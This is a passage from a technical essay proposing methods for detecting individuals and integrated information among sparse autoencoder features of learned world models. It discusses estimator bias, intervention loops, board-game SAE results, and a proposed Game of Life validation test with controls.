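The fire appears to persist because its competitor persists. This false signal is slightly larger than the 0.07 bits left in each fragment after the frozen bit c was split.

Competition also violates φ_s's requirement that the units' next states be independent of one another given the present. A fixed total makes the next states depend on one another unless the present features completely determine them.

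One remedy is to give each feature its own threshold, as the JumpReLU design does, so that one feature can fire without displacing another. The BatchTopK encoder that Miao and colleagues used is a compromise that fixes the total number of active features across a batch of vectors but lets the number in each vector vary. A researcher who already has a TopK dictionary can read the directions without TopK selection, as in the remedy for flicker, and apply a separate threshold to each.

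Reading the directions also helps with features that are rarely selected. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a dictionary can contain exactly the right direction for something while the matching encoder entry is almost never in the top k. Comparing directions would count that feature as a success, but its on/off record would be nearly constant and have almost no autonomy.

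### Setting features that overlap

Interventional measures need units that a researcher can set one at a time. When a dictionary has more features than the latent vector has coordinates, the directions can't all be independent, and some settings cancel out. The smallest example has three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

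Setting all three features to 1 gives d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = (0, 0), the same latent vector as setting all three to 0. The world model receives the same input in both cases, so it must respond in the same way. No encoder, however well trained, can distinguish the two settings afterwards.

For the other settings, suppose the encoder takes dot products with the same three directions and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is on, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the encoder recovers the setting exactly. If the first two are on, the vector is (0.5, 0.866) and the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features on but at half strength. Counting only whether each feature is on or off, the encoder recovers seven of the eight settings and turns the eighth, with all three on, into all three off.

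A single wrong row is enough to create integration. Suppose the world model simply leaves its latent state unchanged, so that three separate things each persist on their own. If all eight settings are equally likely, three truly independent frozen bits would have a whole-minus-parts Φ of 0. Here, the whole predicts 2.75 bits, one feature alone predicts 0.55 and the other two together predict 1.66. So

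Φ = 2.75 − 0.55 − 1.66 ≈ 0.55 bits

The geometry of the dictionary produces all of it. By symmetry, the result is the same whichever feature the researcher separates from the other two, so looking for the weakest cut doesn't help.

The latent states also don't determine which directions a researcher should set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if the data all lie along one line in a space of three or more dimensions, infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these SAEs can use active directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature is sensible to intervene on.

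### Decoding, stepping and re-encoding

A world model doesn't run on features, so each intervention has to pass through the latent vector and back. The researcher can do this in a loop:

1. Encode the latent state z as activations f.
2. Choose new activations f* and add only the difference they make, z* = z + Dec(f*) − Dec(f), where Dec is the SAE's decoder.
3. Encode z* and check that the chosen features have their intended values and that the others haven't changed.
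4. Let the world model take one step from z*, with the same action and the same random draws as in the undisturbed run.
5. Encode the new latent state and compare its activations with those of the undisturbed run.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits robot-control models with the formula in the second step, which preserves the part of the latent state that the SAE misses. It multiplies activations by a chosen factor. This can strengthen or remove an active feature but can't turn on a feature whose activation is zero, so an experiment that needs every combination has to set the new values directly.

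The third step is easy to leave out. If a setting doesn't survive re-encoding, as with the three directions above, a researcher should list it as unreachable instead of adding it to the table of transitions, and report how many such settings there are. If most combinations are unreachable, the features aren't independent units, and φ_s isn't defined for them.

For small sets, Doubrovinski supplies a quantity that is easier to calculate than φ_s. For N equally likely settings against a fixed background, it is

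I = log₂ N − average of log₂ n

Here n is the number of settings that lead to the same response. In the three-directions example, N is 8 and two settings give the same response, so I = 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 bits. A deterministic model needs only one run per setting, and the result has no sampling error for that background. Five on/off features take 32 runs per background, so 300 backgrounds take 9,600 short runs, which is feasible for a small world model. The calculation requires settings that the model can respond to sensibly.

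### States the model never meets

Every arrangement of live and dead cells is a legal state of the Game of Life, but a world model's latent states occupy only part of their space, and setting features can push the model outside that part. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen even when one coordinate is copied from one state to another. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The same problem arises for almost every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The states of the Game of Life form such a box because its cells can be combined freely.

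Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction, shifted a network's internal states away from their natural distribution. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the output may still look right. If that happens in a world model, two features could appear to influence each other through a pathway that is never active in an ordinary run.

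There is some evidence that interventions rarely work through hidden pathways when nobody tunes them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia language models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on internal activity outside its natural range. The true figure could be higher, because the test was much less reliable when every internal unit stayed within its usual range. Interventions optimised to produce a particular answer, however, tended to work through hidden pathways. A researcher should therefore choose settings in advance and avoid adjusting them until the predicted ball moves as intended.

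The closest experiment on a world model suggests that a single feature is often too small a unit to set. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent model with a 192-dimensional state to predict two colliding discs. The training data included runs in which they had changed one component of one disc's velocity. They then tried to produce such a change by editing the latent state once and letting the model predict 12 steps on its own. The smallest edit that met all their criteria changed the state along four directions, by amounts calculated from the current state of both discs. It succeeded on at least two of three newly trained models, which was their criterion for replication.

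This is encouraging because a compact edit had a lasting and specific effect. However, the effect spread from the four directions to the rest of the latent state within one step, so those directions aren't a closed unit. Edits to position also failed the controls for specificity, similar to orikabeli's failed attempts to move a block. Liu and Chen found their four directions by comparing each run with an altered version from the simulator, which someone looking for unknown individuals doesn't have.

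### The number of cuts and the bias from counting

Estimating a measure from recordings involves a search as well as a calculation. A set of m units can be cut into two parts in

2^(m−1) − 1

ways. That is 15 for five features, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. If a researcher also wants to consider every possible set within twenty features, there are about 1.7 billion combinations of set and cut. IIT 4.0 also allows cuts into more than two parts and cuts in only one direction. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, puts the growth of that search at n!, which for twenty units is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

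Even a single calculation can mislead. The plug-in estimator counts how often each combination occurs and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Chance patterns in a finite sample make this too high on average. For two independent variables with a and b possible states, a standard approximation of the excess from N independent samples is

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

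Two sets of five on/off features have 32 states each, so with 10,000 samples the excess is 31 × 31 / 13,863, or about 0.07 bits. This is as large as the A* of one fragment in the splitting example. Ten times as many samples would cut it to 0.007 bits. The excess is also smaller if many of the 32 combinations never occur, as is likely with sparse features.

Leakage is much harder to estimate, because nC compares the set and its surroundings separately for each present state of the set. The formula gains a factor equal to the number of those states:

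(a − 1)(b − 1)c / (2N ln 2) bits

With five features in the set and five in the surroundings, this comes to 2.2 bits at 10,000 samples. The approximation is no longer accurate at that point, because most of the 32,768 possible combinations will never appear, but a plug-in estimate of nC from these data would still be mostly bias.

Successive frames aren't independent, which makes estimation even harder. A recording of 100 runs with 100 frames each has 10,000 frames, but only 100 independent samples of anything that stays fixed throughout a run. For such things, the number of runs matters more than their length.

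### Choosing an estimator

Other estimators avoid counting combinations, at the price of different errors:

| Estimator | Method | Main difficulty with SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Counts combinations of on/off or binned values | Too high when combinations are numerous compared with samples |
| Gaussian | Calculates information from correlations alone | Activations are mostly zero and far from Gaussian |
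| Nearest-neighbour | Uses distances between samples to judge how densely they are packed | Identical zeros give distances of zero, and accuracy falls as the number of features rises |
| Neural | Trains networks to predict the next state, or to tell real pairs of states from shuffled ones | The result depends on how well the networks were trained |

The Gaussian method needs the least data. For two sets of five variables and 10,000 samples, its excess is only about 0.002 bits. It can also do fairly well on binary data, giving an A* of 0.085 bits for one random fragment of the frozen bit c, where the true value is 0.074. But for the frozen bit itself, whose successive values match perfectly, it gives infinity instead of 1 bit. And if a lamp lights exactly when two coins differ, it gives zero bits for the information the coins carry about the lamp, although the two coins together determine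 the lamp's state.

Neural prediction is probably the most practical choice for nC. It works like the test for missing state, except that the second network receives the surroundings as well as the set's present state. The difference between the two networks' average log losses on new runs, in bits, estimates the leakage. This estimate tends to be too low, because an imperfectly trained second network usually misses some of the available information, whereas the plug-in estimate tends to be too high. If the two estimates nearly agree, there is probably enough data.

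For integration, Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, offer a method that avoids searching over cuts. They look at all pairs made of one present variable X_i and one future variable Y_j. Among all distributions that agree with the real one on these pairs, they find the one with the least total information, W, and subtract it from the actual total:

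M = I(X;Y) − W

M is the information that no set of pairwise relationships can account for. For Gaussian variables, finding W is a convex optimisation problem with a single best solution, which standard methods find efficiently. In tests on artificial Gaussian data, the error in W was below 1 per cent at 10,000 samples for every system size tried. M was also applied to recordings from mouse brains, in groups of up to 11 signals. The method for non-Gaussian data replaces each variable's values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order. This would be awkward for features, because a variable that is zero 99 per cent of the time has almost no rank order to keep.

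M has a more serious drawback for moving objects. Liardi and colleagues tested it on a system in which each variable copies itself, one in which each copies the other, and one that behaves like XOR. Apart from small numerical errors, only the last had any higher-order information. When a ball rolls from patch 12 to patch 13, the activation at one patch is largely a copy of the earlier activation at the other, so M would be close to zero even though the ball is a valid individual.

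Griffith defends a similar result. Two units that swap values score 2 bits on the cause side of the IIT 4.0 formula and 0 on Griffith's alternative, which is based on synergy. Synergy is the information available only from several sources combined. Griffith argues that 0 is correct because the information never comes together in one place. That may be a good argument about consciousness, but an individual that moves has to pass its information from one unit to another. M is therefore better suited to units that already follow an object.

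### Integrated information in cells with continuous values

The closest thing to a test of these methods on continuous units is work on neural cellular automata, in which a small trained network updates every cell and each cell holds several continuous values. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) studied eight automata that had learned to grow an image of a lizard from a single cell and repair it after damage. The finished lizard had about 500 live cells, each with 16 values, or channels.

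They sorted the values of every pair of channels within each cell into eight equally full bins, then applied integrated information decomposition, which divides the information that two variables carry about their joint future into 16 parts. Synergy was the largest of the three parts they reported. Information unique to one channel was about half as large, and redundant information, which both channels carried, was smaller by a factor of about ten. All three increased after damage.

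This shows that the calculation is practical for continuous values, but it doesn't find individuals. The cells were given in advance and each calculation covered only one cell, so high synergy between two of a cell's channels doesn't show where the lizard ends. The method also doesn't extend easily to larger groups. A related decomposition with several sources and one target has 18 terms for three sources and 7,579 for five. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes such calculations as too complex for more than a few features, even after averaging groups of terms.

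Binning may also have affected the size of the results. Two channels with eight bins each have 64 joint states, so the formula for plug-in bias gives 0.29 bits for the pair at 10,000 samples, but 0.004 for a single channel. Synergy is what remains of the pair's information after subtracting the information available from simpler sources, so most of the bias would end up in the synergy estimate. Anyone repeating the analysis on SAE features should subtract a shuffled baseline before interpreting high synergy as integration.

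A second analysis by Masumori and colleagues shows how to get a result that depends less on the bins. They estimated transfer entropy, the information that one cell adds about a neighbour's next value beyond the neighbour's own present value. Near a wound, more information flowed towards the damage than away from it, and further out the direction reversed. The amounts changed between 4, 8 and 16 bins, but this pattern remained. The formula for conditional bias gives roughly 0.01, 0.14 and 1.3 bits for these settings with the 2,000 time steps they used, which would be enough to change the amounts considerably. But they subtracted the flow in one direction from the flow in the other, which cancels any bias that is equal in both directions. Such comparisons are safer than absolute values for features too. Masumori and colleagues also warn that a common cause could produce some of the apparent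 flow, so it doesn't prove that one cell affects the other.

### Labelling features instead of searching subsets

A different way to avoid the search is to fit a model that assigns each unit a role. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, label every observed element as internal to an object, part of its boundary or part of the environment. The model has a hidden variable for each role, z for the inside, b for the boundary and s for the environment, and their rates of change are

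ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

The inside and the environment never appear in each other's equations, so they can influence each other only through the boundary. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the labels and hidden variables, then improves the equations, favouring simple dynamics. With m features and three labels, it estimates 3m probabilities at each step instead of examining 2^m sets.

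This approach is attractive here mainly because the labels can change over time. As a fuse burns, the flame moves along it and the material in the flame changes, so an element that is environment at one moment can be flame at the next. Beck and Ramstead report correct labels for a fuse, a Newton's cradle, the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaos) and a simulated cell. The same approach could follow a ball from "ball feature at patch 12" to "ball feature at patch 13" without a separate tracker. It also partly fills the gap that Biehl found in earlier accounts based on Markov blankets.

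All four tests were simple simulations, and none used SAE features. This kind of algorithm can also settle on different labels from different starting points, so it needs several runs. The hardest problem will probably be dense influence between the features in a single latent vector, which would leave no boundary between an inside and an outside. Beck and Ramstead say that a Markov blanket indicates only a possible division of a system into two interacting parts. Labelling is therefore best used to propose candidates, which the researcher then scores with A* and nC on different data.

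### A workable procedure

The following procedure should be feasible for a small world model:

1. Divide the recordings by run into a search half and a test half, so that no run contributes to both.
2. Group the fragments of split features, then record each group as on or off with its own threshold. Repeat the analysis with "off" and three positive bins.
3. On the search half, use dynamic labels to propose a few dozen candidate sets of at most five groups each. The surroundings should include the rest of the features and the reconstruction error.
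4. On the test half, estimate A* by counting and by neural prediction, and nC by neural prediction. Where the two estimates of A* differ widely, collect more runs before drawing a conclusion.
5. Check all the two-way cuts of each candidate, at most 15, for parts that predict their own futures equally well when separate.
6. For the candidates that remain, try every reachable setting against several hundred backgrounds, using the loop of decoding, stepping and re-encoding.
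7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on shuffled data.

The right shuffle depends on the quantity. For A*, the researcher should pair the present states of one run with the next states of another. Shuffling frames within a run wouldn't work, because a frozen bit has the same value in every frame and would keep its full A*. Pairing whole runs also preserves the similarity between neighbouring frames, so the control has the same shortage of independent samples as the real data. For nC, the set's present and next states should stay together, while the surroundings come from another run in which the set had the same present state.

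TopK needs a separate control. The researcher can take each feature's pre-selection values from a different run, combine them into artificial vectors and apply TopK to these vectors. This preserves each feature's own history but removes any real connection between features. In the example of the street light and the fire, the fire's feature would still have an A* of 0.08 bits in this control, which would show that the competition produced the signal.

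Each shuffled dataset has to go through the search for candidates as well as the final scoring. Among many candidates, a few will score well by luck, so comparing the best real score with an average shuffled score would overstate the result. The best real score should instead be compared with the best score from each shuffled dataset. The probability that it exceeds all of 99 shuffled scores by chance is at most 1 per cent.

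## Testing the substitution where the true cells are known

A comparison with shuffled data can show that a detected individual isn't a product of chance, but not that it is a whole ball, because half a ball, or a ball joined to its shadow, can pass the same test. Checking this requires a world whose smallest parts and individuals are already known, so that the same measure can be run on both the true parts and the features. If the model predicts that world accurately, any difference between the two results comes from using features in place of the true parts.

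No one appears to have published this comparison. The closest evidence comes from networks trained on board games, where researchers have checked whether SAE features correspond to squares on the board.

### Squares on a game board

Each square on an Othello board has a fixed place and is empty, black or white. Players take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT, the network in most of these studies, is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of moves. It never receives the board as input, but linear probes can still recover the board almost perfectly. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), they identified 99.4 per cent of squares correctly.

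In an early attempt in 2024, an SAE with 1,024 features matched only 9 of the 180 board features that probes could find, with a match defined as an AUROC above 0.9. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is easier than detecting whose disc is on it. Later changes to the training raised the number to 33. One feature that matched no single square fired when five squares in a line were all white. This looks like composition, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

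He and colleagues reported more success with Othello in the same year. They found every type of feature known from probing, including features for the disc on a particular square. But a dictionary can contain every type of feature and still lack features for most of the squares.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced two scores that make such results comparable. Both start from a list of board properties, such as "there is a knight on f3", and count a feature as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For a feature and a property, the precision P is how often the property holds when the feature is on, and the recall R is how often the feature is on when the property holds. The F1 score combines them:

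F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each property. Board reconstruction uses many features together. It labels each feature with every property that holds at least 95 per cent of the time when the feature is on. In new games, it counts a piece as present if any feature with the matching label is on, and its score is the F1 of the resulting board against the real one.

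Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for chess and more than 500 for Othello. These are the best scores:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

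An appendix gives lower chess scores for the SAE on the trained network, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

Splitting can explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage. Suppose four features each fire for a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Together they reconstruct the knight perfectly, but each one alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. A measure of individuality would have the same difficulty here as with the frozen bit c, where one of four random fragments had an A* of 0.01 bits. A high reconstruction score shows that the dictionary contains the board, but not that it has one feature per square.

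The SAE's coverage score of 0.52 on Othello may understate its performance. Cao and colleagues used the same scoring software and point out that it leaves out empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations of square and state, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.67. If that limit applies here, the SAE reached 78 per cent of the maximum. The probes' score of 0.99 exceeds the limit, so the published scores for SAEs and probes may not be comparable.

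The results also depend on the type of SAE. Cao and colleagues compared eight types, each with 8,192 features and roughly 180 to 260 active at a time, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. A researcher who tried only the worst type might conclude that the network's latent state doesn't divide into squares.

Even when features do track a square, there may be many of them. Zhang (2026; not the Zhang who probed IRIS), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a network for 6 × 6 Othello. Ten features in one layer concerned whether the opponent had a disc on a particular square. Setting all ten to zero raised the probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc from 20.0 to 34.1 per cent. Changing an unrelated feature raised it only to 20.4 per cent. The network therefore uses these features, at least in the single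 game tested, but a researcher would have to group ten features to get one square.

The choice of layer matters too. Simple rules about the game almost perfectly described 36 per cent of Zhang's SAE features in the first layer, but only 7 per cent in the last. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found that early layers of OthelloGPT represent fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while deeper ones reflect changes to the discs. Since individuality is about change over time, the layer with the most readable features isn't necessarily the right one for detecting individuals.

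### From squares to individuals

Features that recovered every square would be good units, but Othello is a poor setting for detecting individuals. A disc stays on its square until the end of the game and can only change colour. It never passes from one unit to another, so Othello can't test the problem that gliders pose.

There is also a complication in how OthelloGPT represents discs. It encodes them as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), not as black or white. A black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "theirs" at every move, although nothing has happened to it. Suppose a square is empty, black or white with equal probability and stays that way throughout the recording. The feature "mine" has these values at two successive moves:

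| | Next move on | Next move off |
|---|---|---|
| On now | 0 | 1/3 |
| Off now | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For a constant square, the feature "mine" has an A* of 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25 bits. The feature "theirs" provides the remaining information, so the nC of "mine" is 0.67 bits. The square therefore appears to leak more than twice as much information as it retains, even though it never changes. Comparing every second move solves this, raising A* to 0.92 bits and lowering nC to 0. Karvonen and colleagues similarly avoided the alternation by using only the latent vectors just before White's moves.

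Chess is more promising because its pieces move and remain the same pieces. A list of moves determines which of White's two knights is which, even though they look identical. A researcher could test whether a set of features keeps identifying the same knight, and not the other, as it moves from f3 to e5. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether features identify the pieces on each square, as well as facts such as whether a player is in check, but they scored each position separately and didn't follow pieces from move to move.

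Cao and colleagues did study change over time, by looking for illegal moves. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and kept the rest of the list. At each move they measured how far the latent vector had travelled:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

Steps that were shorter than usual for that point in the game counted as evidence of an illegal move. The final score compares the four steps starting with the suspect move with the four before it. It needs no labelled examples of illegal moves.

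The score separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.68 on raw latent vectors and about 0.75 on the features of a Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is on and how strongly. A linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94. The improvement over raw latent vectors is encouraging because it means SAE features can make some violations of a world's rules easier to detect. However, the step length reduces all 8,192 features to one number, so it can't show which of them belong together.

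OthelloGPT also differs from the world models considered so far in that, through attention, each new latent vector depends on the whole list of moves and not just on the previous latent vector. The check for hidden state could therefore find leakage even if the dictionary left nothing out.

### Networks that have learned cellular automata

A cellular automaton avoids these complications, as long as a network can learn its rule exactly. Guo and Liu (2026) tested this in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, using an 8 × 8 grid whose opposite edges join. Each network received eight successive grids and had to predict the next eight. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. If a network gets 99.9 per cent of cells right and its errors are independent, about two in five of its predictions still fail.

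| Network | Game of Life | Rules absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 18.9% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 100% | 85.6% |
| Transformer, 2 layers, one-dimensional rotary positions | 39.1% | 17.2% |
| The same transformer with two-dimensional positions | 100% | 15.8% |
| Transformer, 2 layers, given each cell's previous neighbourhood | 100% | 99.9% |
| Diffusion model that generates all eight grids together | 24.9% | 0% |

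The 39.1 per cent result shows how easily a network can miss the local structure of a grid. That transformer reads the cells row by row as one long line, so cells that touch on the grid can be far apart in the line. About 95 per cent of its errors were at the edges, where the grid wraps around. Encoding row and column separately removed the errors without adding parameters.

A test of SAE features needs only one rule, so the right-hand column matters less here. Several ordinary networks can run the Game of Life exactly, at least on a small grid.

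The number of steps predicted at once also matters. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, trained transformers on one-dimensional automata and tested them on new rules. The transformers predicted 96 per cent of cells correctly in the next state, but only 80 per cent when they had to skip a state. When training included the intermediate states, predicting one, two, three and four steps ahead took about 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers. A network that predicts several steps at once probably computes the intermediate states in successive layers, so one layer's dictionary would miss some of them. For detecting individuals, it's simpler to use a model that predicts one step at a time.

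Latent states can contain the grid even when training doesn't require it. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) describes recurrent networks trained to predict a Game of Life grid several steps ahead, with no training signal for the steps between. Decoding their internal states into images showed that the networks often learned the intermediate grids before the final one. This is encouraging for the test, but decoding a whole grid doesn't divide the latent state into units.

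No published study appears to have trained an SAE on a network that had learned a cellular automaton, or to have computed a measure of individuality or integration over the SAE features of a world model. The experiment below would do both.

### The proposed Game of Life test

1. Generate runs of the Game of Life on a 32 × 32 grid with joined edges. Train on random starting grids. For the test recordings, place up to four gliders at random, along with blocks (squares of four live cells that never change) and blinkers (lines of three live cells that alternate between horizontal and vertical).
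2. Train a world model with an encoder, a one-step dynamics model and a decoder. Keep only test recordings that it predicts exactly.
3. Search the true cells for gliders, blocks and blinkers, and link each one from step to step. This gives the answer key.
4. Run the measure of individuality on the true cells and compare its results with the answer key.
5. Train SAEs of several sizes, with about ten seeds each, and run the same measure on their features.
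6. Locate every detected individual in space and time, and score its overlap with the individuals found from the true cells.
7. Delete one glider, first in the true grid and then through its features, and compare what follows.

If the latent state in the second step has a separate vector for every cell, as in many convolutional networks, the features are already divided along the true grid and the test is too easy. A better design uses two versions of the model. One has a vector for each of 64 patches of 4 × 4 cells, and the other compresses the whole grid into a single vector, as LeWM does with an image.

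The model also has to be extremely accurate. Otherwise a glider might vanish because of a prediction error, and we would wrongly attribute its disappearance to the features. A run of 32 steps contains 32,768 cell predictions. If each were right with probability 0.9999 and the errors were independent, only about 4 per cent of runs would be free of errors.

A program can easily generate the ground truth by searching for the sixteen configurations of a glider surrounded by dead cells and linking successive ones by Beer's light-cone criterion. Collisions need a separate category, since there may be no right answer about which glider survives.

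The fourth step separates faults in the measure from faults in the features. Some measures would fail even on the true cells. Suppose a single glider starts at a random position and orientation on an otherwise empty grid. Any given cell is live in 5 of every 1,024 cases, and three of a glider's five live cells survive each step. These are the results for one fixed cell and for a 3 × 3 window that moves with the glider:

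| Unit | A* | nC |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed cell | 0.019 bits | 0.025 bits |
| A window that moves with the glider | 4 bits | 0 |

The window has sixteen possible contents, and each determines the next, which gives it log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The fixed cell leaks more than it retains, even though it is a true cell of a fully known world. The search therefore has to allow candidates that move, whether the units are cells or features. Beck and Ramstead's dynamic labels are one option. For the patch version, a simpler option is to link active groups in neighbouring patches from one step to the next.

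The SAEs should use a separate threshold for each feature. Besides the dependence that TopK creates, Zhang found in early experiments on Othello that fixing the number of active features made the features much harder to interpret, because simple positions had to activate as many as complicated ones. Seven sizes, two levels of sparsity and ten seeds make 140 dictionaries for each version of the model. That is a lot of training but realistic, since Karvonen and colleagues trained over a thousand.

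### Scoring overlap and interventions

The overlap score used to compare individuals from different dictionaries can also be used here, but the detected and true individuals must be at the same resolution. A glider always fits in a 3 × 3 box, but that box can overlap one, two or four patches. Averaged over many positions, the patches it touches contain 36 cells. A patch-based method that tracked the glider perfectly would therefore score only 9/36, or 25 per cent, against the true box. Its output should instead be compared with the set of patches that the true glider occupies.

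For the single-vector version, the researcher can again locate an individual by subtracting its contribution and seeing which decoded cells change.

An average overlap can hide important errors, so the results should also include the share of true individuals that have a match and the share of detections that do. If a recording contains 100 true individuals and the search makes 120 detections, 90 of which match, it has found 90 per cent of the individuals and 75 per cent of its detections are correct. Each match should cover the whole track, so a detection that follows one glider for ten steps and then jumps to another should count as an error.

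In the seventh step, the researcher deletes a glider's five live cells in the Game of Life and runs the rule again to get the exact consequences, which isn't possible with video. If subtracting the glider's features from the latent state gives the same future, the features have captured that glider and its effects. The most useful recordings contain two identical gliders far apart, because only one should disappear. Others should have a glider on course to hit a block, which should survive once the glider is gone.

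### Controls

| Units | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw coordinates of the latent state | The SAE isn't necessary |
| Random directions, with the same number active | The learned directions aren't necessary |
| SAE features of an untrained network | The result doesn't depend on learning the rule |

The untrained network is the hardest control to interpret. In Karvonen and colleagues' Othello test, its reconstruction score was 0.08, compared with 0.95 after training. That difference is convincing because the network receives only moves and has to compute the board. But a Game of Life model receives the grid itself, and even an untrained encoder usually preserves much of its input. An SAE trained on such an encoder could find a glider just because the glider is in the input.

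The solution is to give the model one real grid and then let it run on its own predictions. After eight steps, none of the glider's starting cells is live, so a copy of the original grid is no longer enough to locate it. The score should use only states from step eight onward. Blocks never move, and blinkers return to the same cells every two steps, so they need to be scored separately.

Karvonen and colleagues also show how controls can reveal that a test is too easy. On an untrained chess network, SAE features predicted whether a player still had a queen with an F1 score of 0.95, almost as well as on the trained network. The first layer of the trained network contains very little information about the board, and an SAE on that layer had a board reconstruction score of 0.01. When they also counted pieces still on their starting squares, the score rose to 0.52, because early in a game most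 pieces' positions can be predicted from the move number alone. For the same reason, gliders in the test recordings should start at random places and phases. If they always started in the same corner, a feature that recorded only elapsed time could be used to locate them.

To test random directions, the researcher should substitute them for the dictionary and keep everything else the same, including the number of active features and the grouping method. In the patch version, even random directions may detect that something is present in a patch, and that might be enough to follow a glider when there are few on the grid. This shortcut is less useful in recordings where gliders, blocks and blinkers are close together.

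### What would count for and against

The researcher should set the pass mark before seeing any results. A reasonable one would require the measure, when applied to the features, to find at least 90 per cent of the gliders it finds from the true cells, across a range of dictionary sizes and in at least nine of ten seeds. The features should also beat all three controls by a clear margin and pass the deletion test.

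| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Features agree with cells, and the controls do much worse | Strong support for the substitution in this world |
| Features and raw coordinates do equally well | The latent state already provides usable units |
| SAEs do equally well on trained and untrained networks | The features reflect the input, not the learned rule |
| Features succeed at only one dictionary size | The choice of size is doing much of the work |
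| Features find single gliders but merge two identical ones | Features detect kinds of things, not individuals |
| Features agree on location but fail the deletion test | Features are useful for tracking but not for intervention |
| The measure fails on the true cells | No conclusion about features |

The patch version seems more likely to pass, because pairing features with patches gives them a location. The single-vector version is the harder test and probably the more informative one. Huang and colleagues found that a summary vector loses much of the information about which properties belong to which object, so the expected failure in this version is merging identical gliders.

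Failing this test would be stronger evidence against the method than passing it would be evidence that the method works on ordinary video. The Game of Life has no noise or camera movement, and each cell has only two states. Features that can't find a glider under these conditions are unlikely to do better with an animal in a forest. If they pass, the next step could be a harder world where the true cells are still known. Guo and Liu plan to render automata with textures, lighting and a moving camera, so that the model has to infer the cells from images.

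### Comparing with exact values of integrated information

A glider test can't easily check φ itself. The revised version of φ_s is zero for every set of Game of Life cells, and every version is impractical to calculate for large sets. Very small noisy networks are better for this. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated φ exactly for networks of four and five binary units. A researcher could train a world model on the states of such a network, train an SAE on the model, and compare the φ of the features with the true value. A four-unit network has only 16 states, so a complete transition table is feasible.

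They also found that a recurrent network and a chain without feedback gave identical outputs for every input at a particular delay, though φ was 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. No amount of such data could distinguish the two, so the world model's training data should include every unit. Recording the units one step at a time but leaving one out was nearly as bad. In one four-unit network, the remaining data were compatible with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, so φ computed from the features of an SAE that omitted one true unit could be meaningless.

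Small errors can also matter, because φ sometimes jumps. φ is the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection. Suppose one cut severs two connections and loses 0.4 bits, while another severs six and loses 1.2 bits. Both lose 0.2 bits per connection, so a tiny change in the network can switch φ between 0.4 and 1.2. He, Wu and colleagues found 849 such jumps in a search of 400 random networks. They also fitted approximate networks that predicted transitions almost perfectly, but 1 per cent of these gave a φ wrong by more than 20 per cent.

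The comparison should therefore use networks whose φ hardly changes when the transition probabilities change slightly. Near a jump in φ, even an excellent set of features could give the wrong value. It is safer there to test whether φ exceeds a fixed threshold, since this can have a definite answer even when the exact value cannot be determined.
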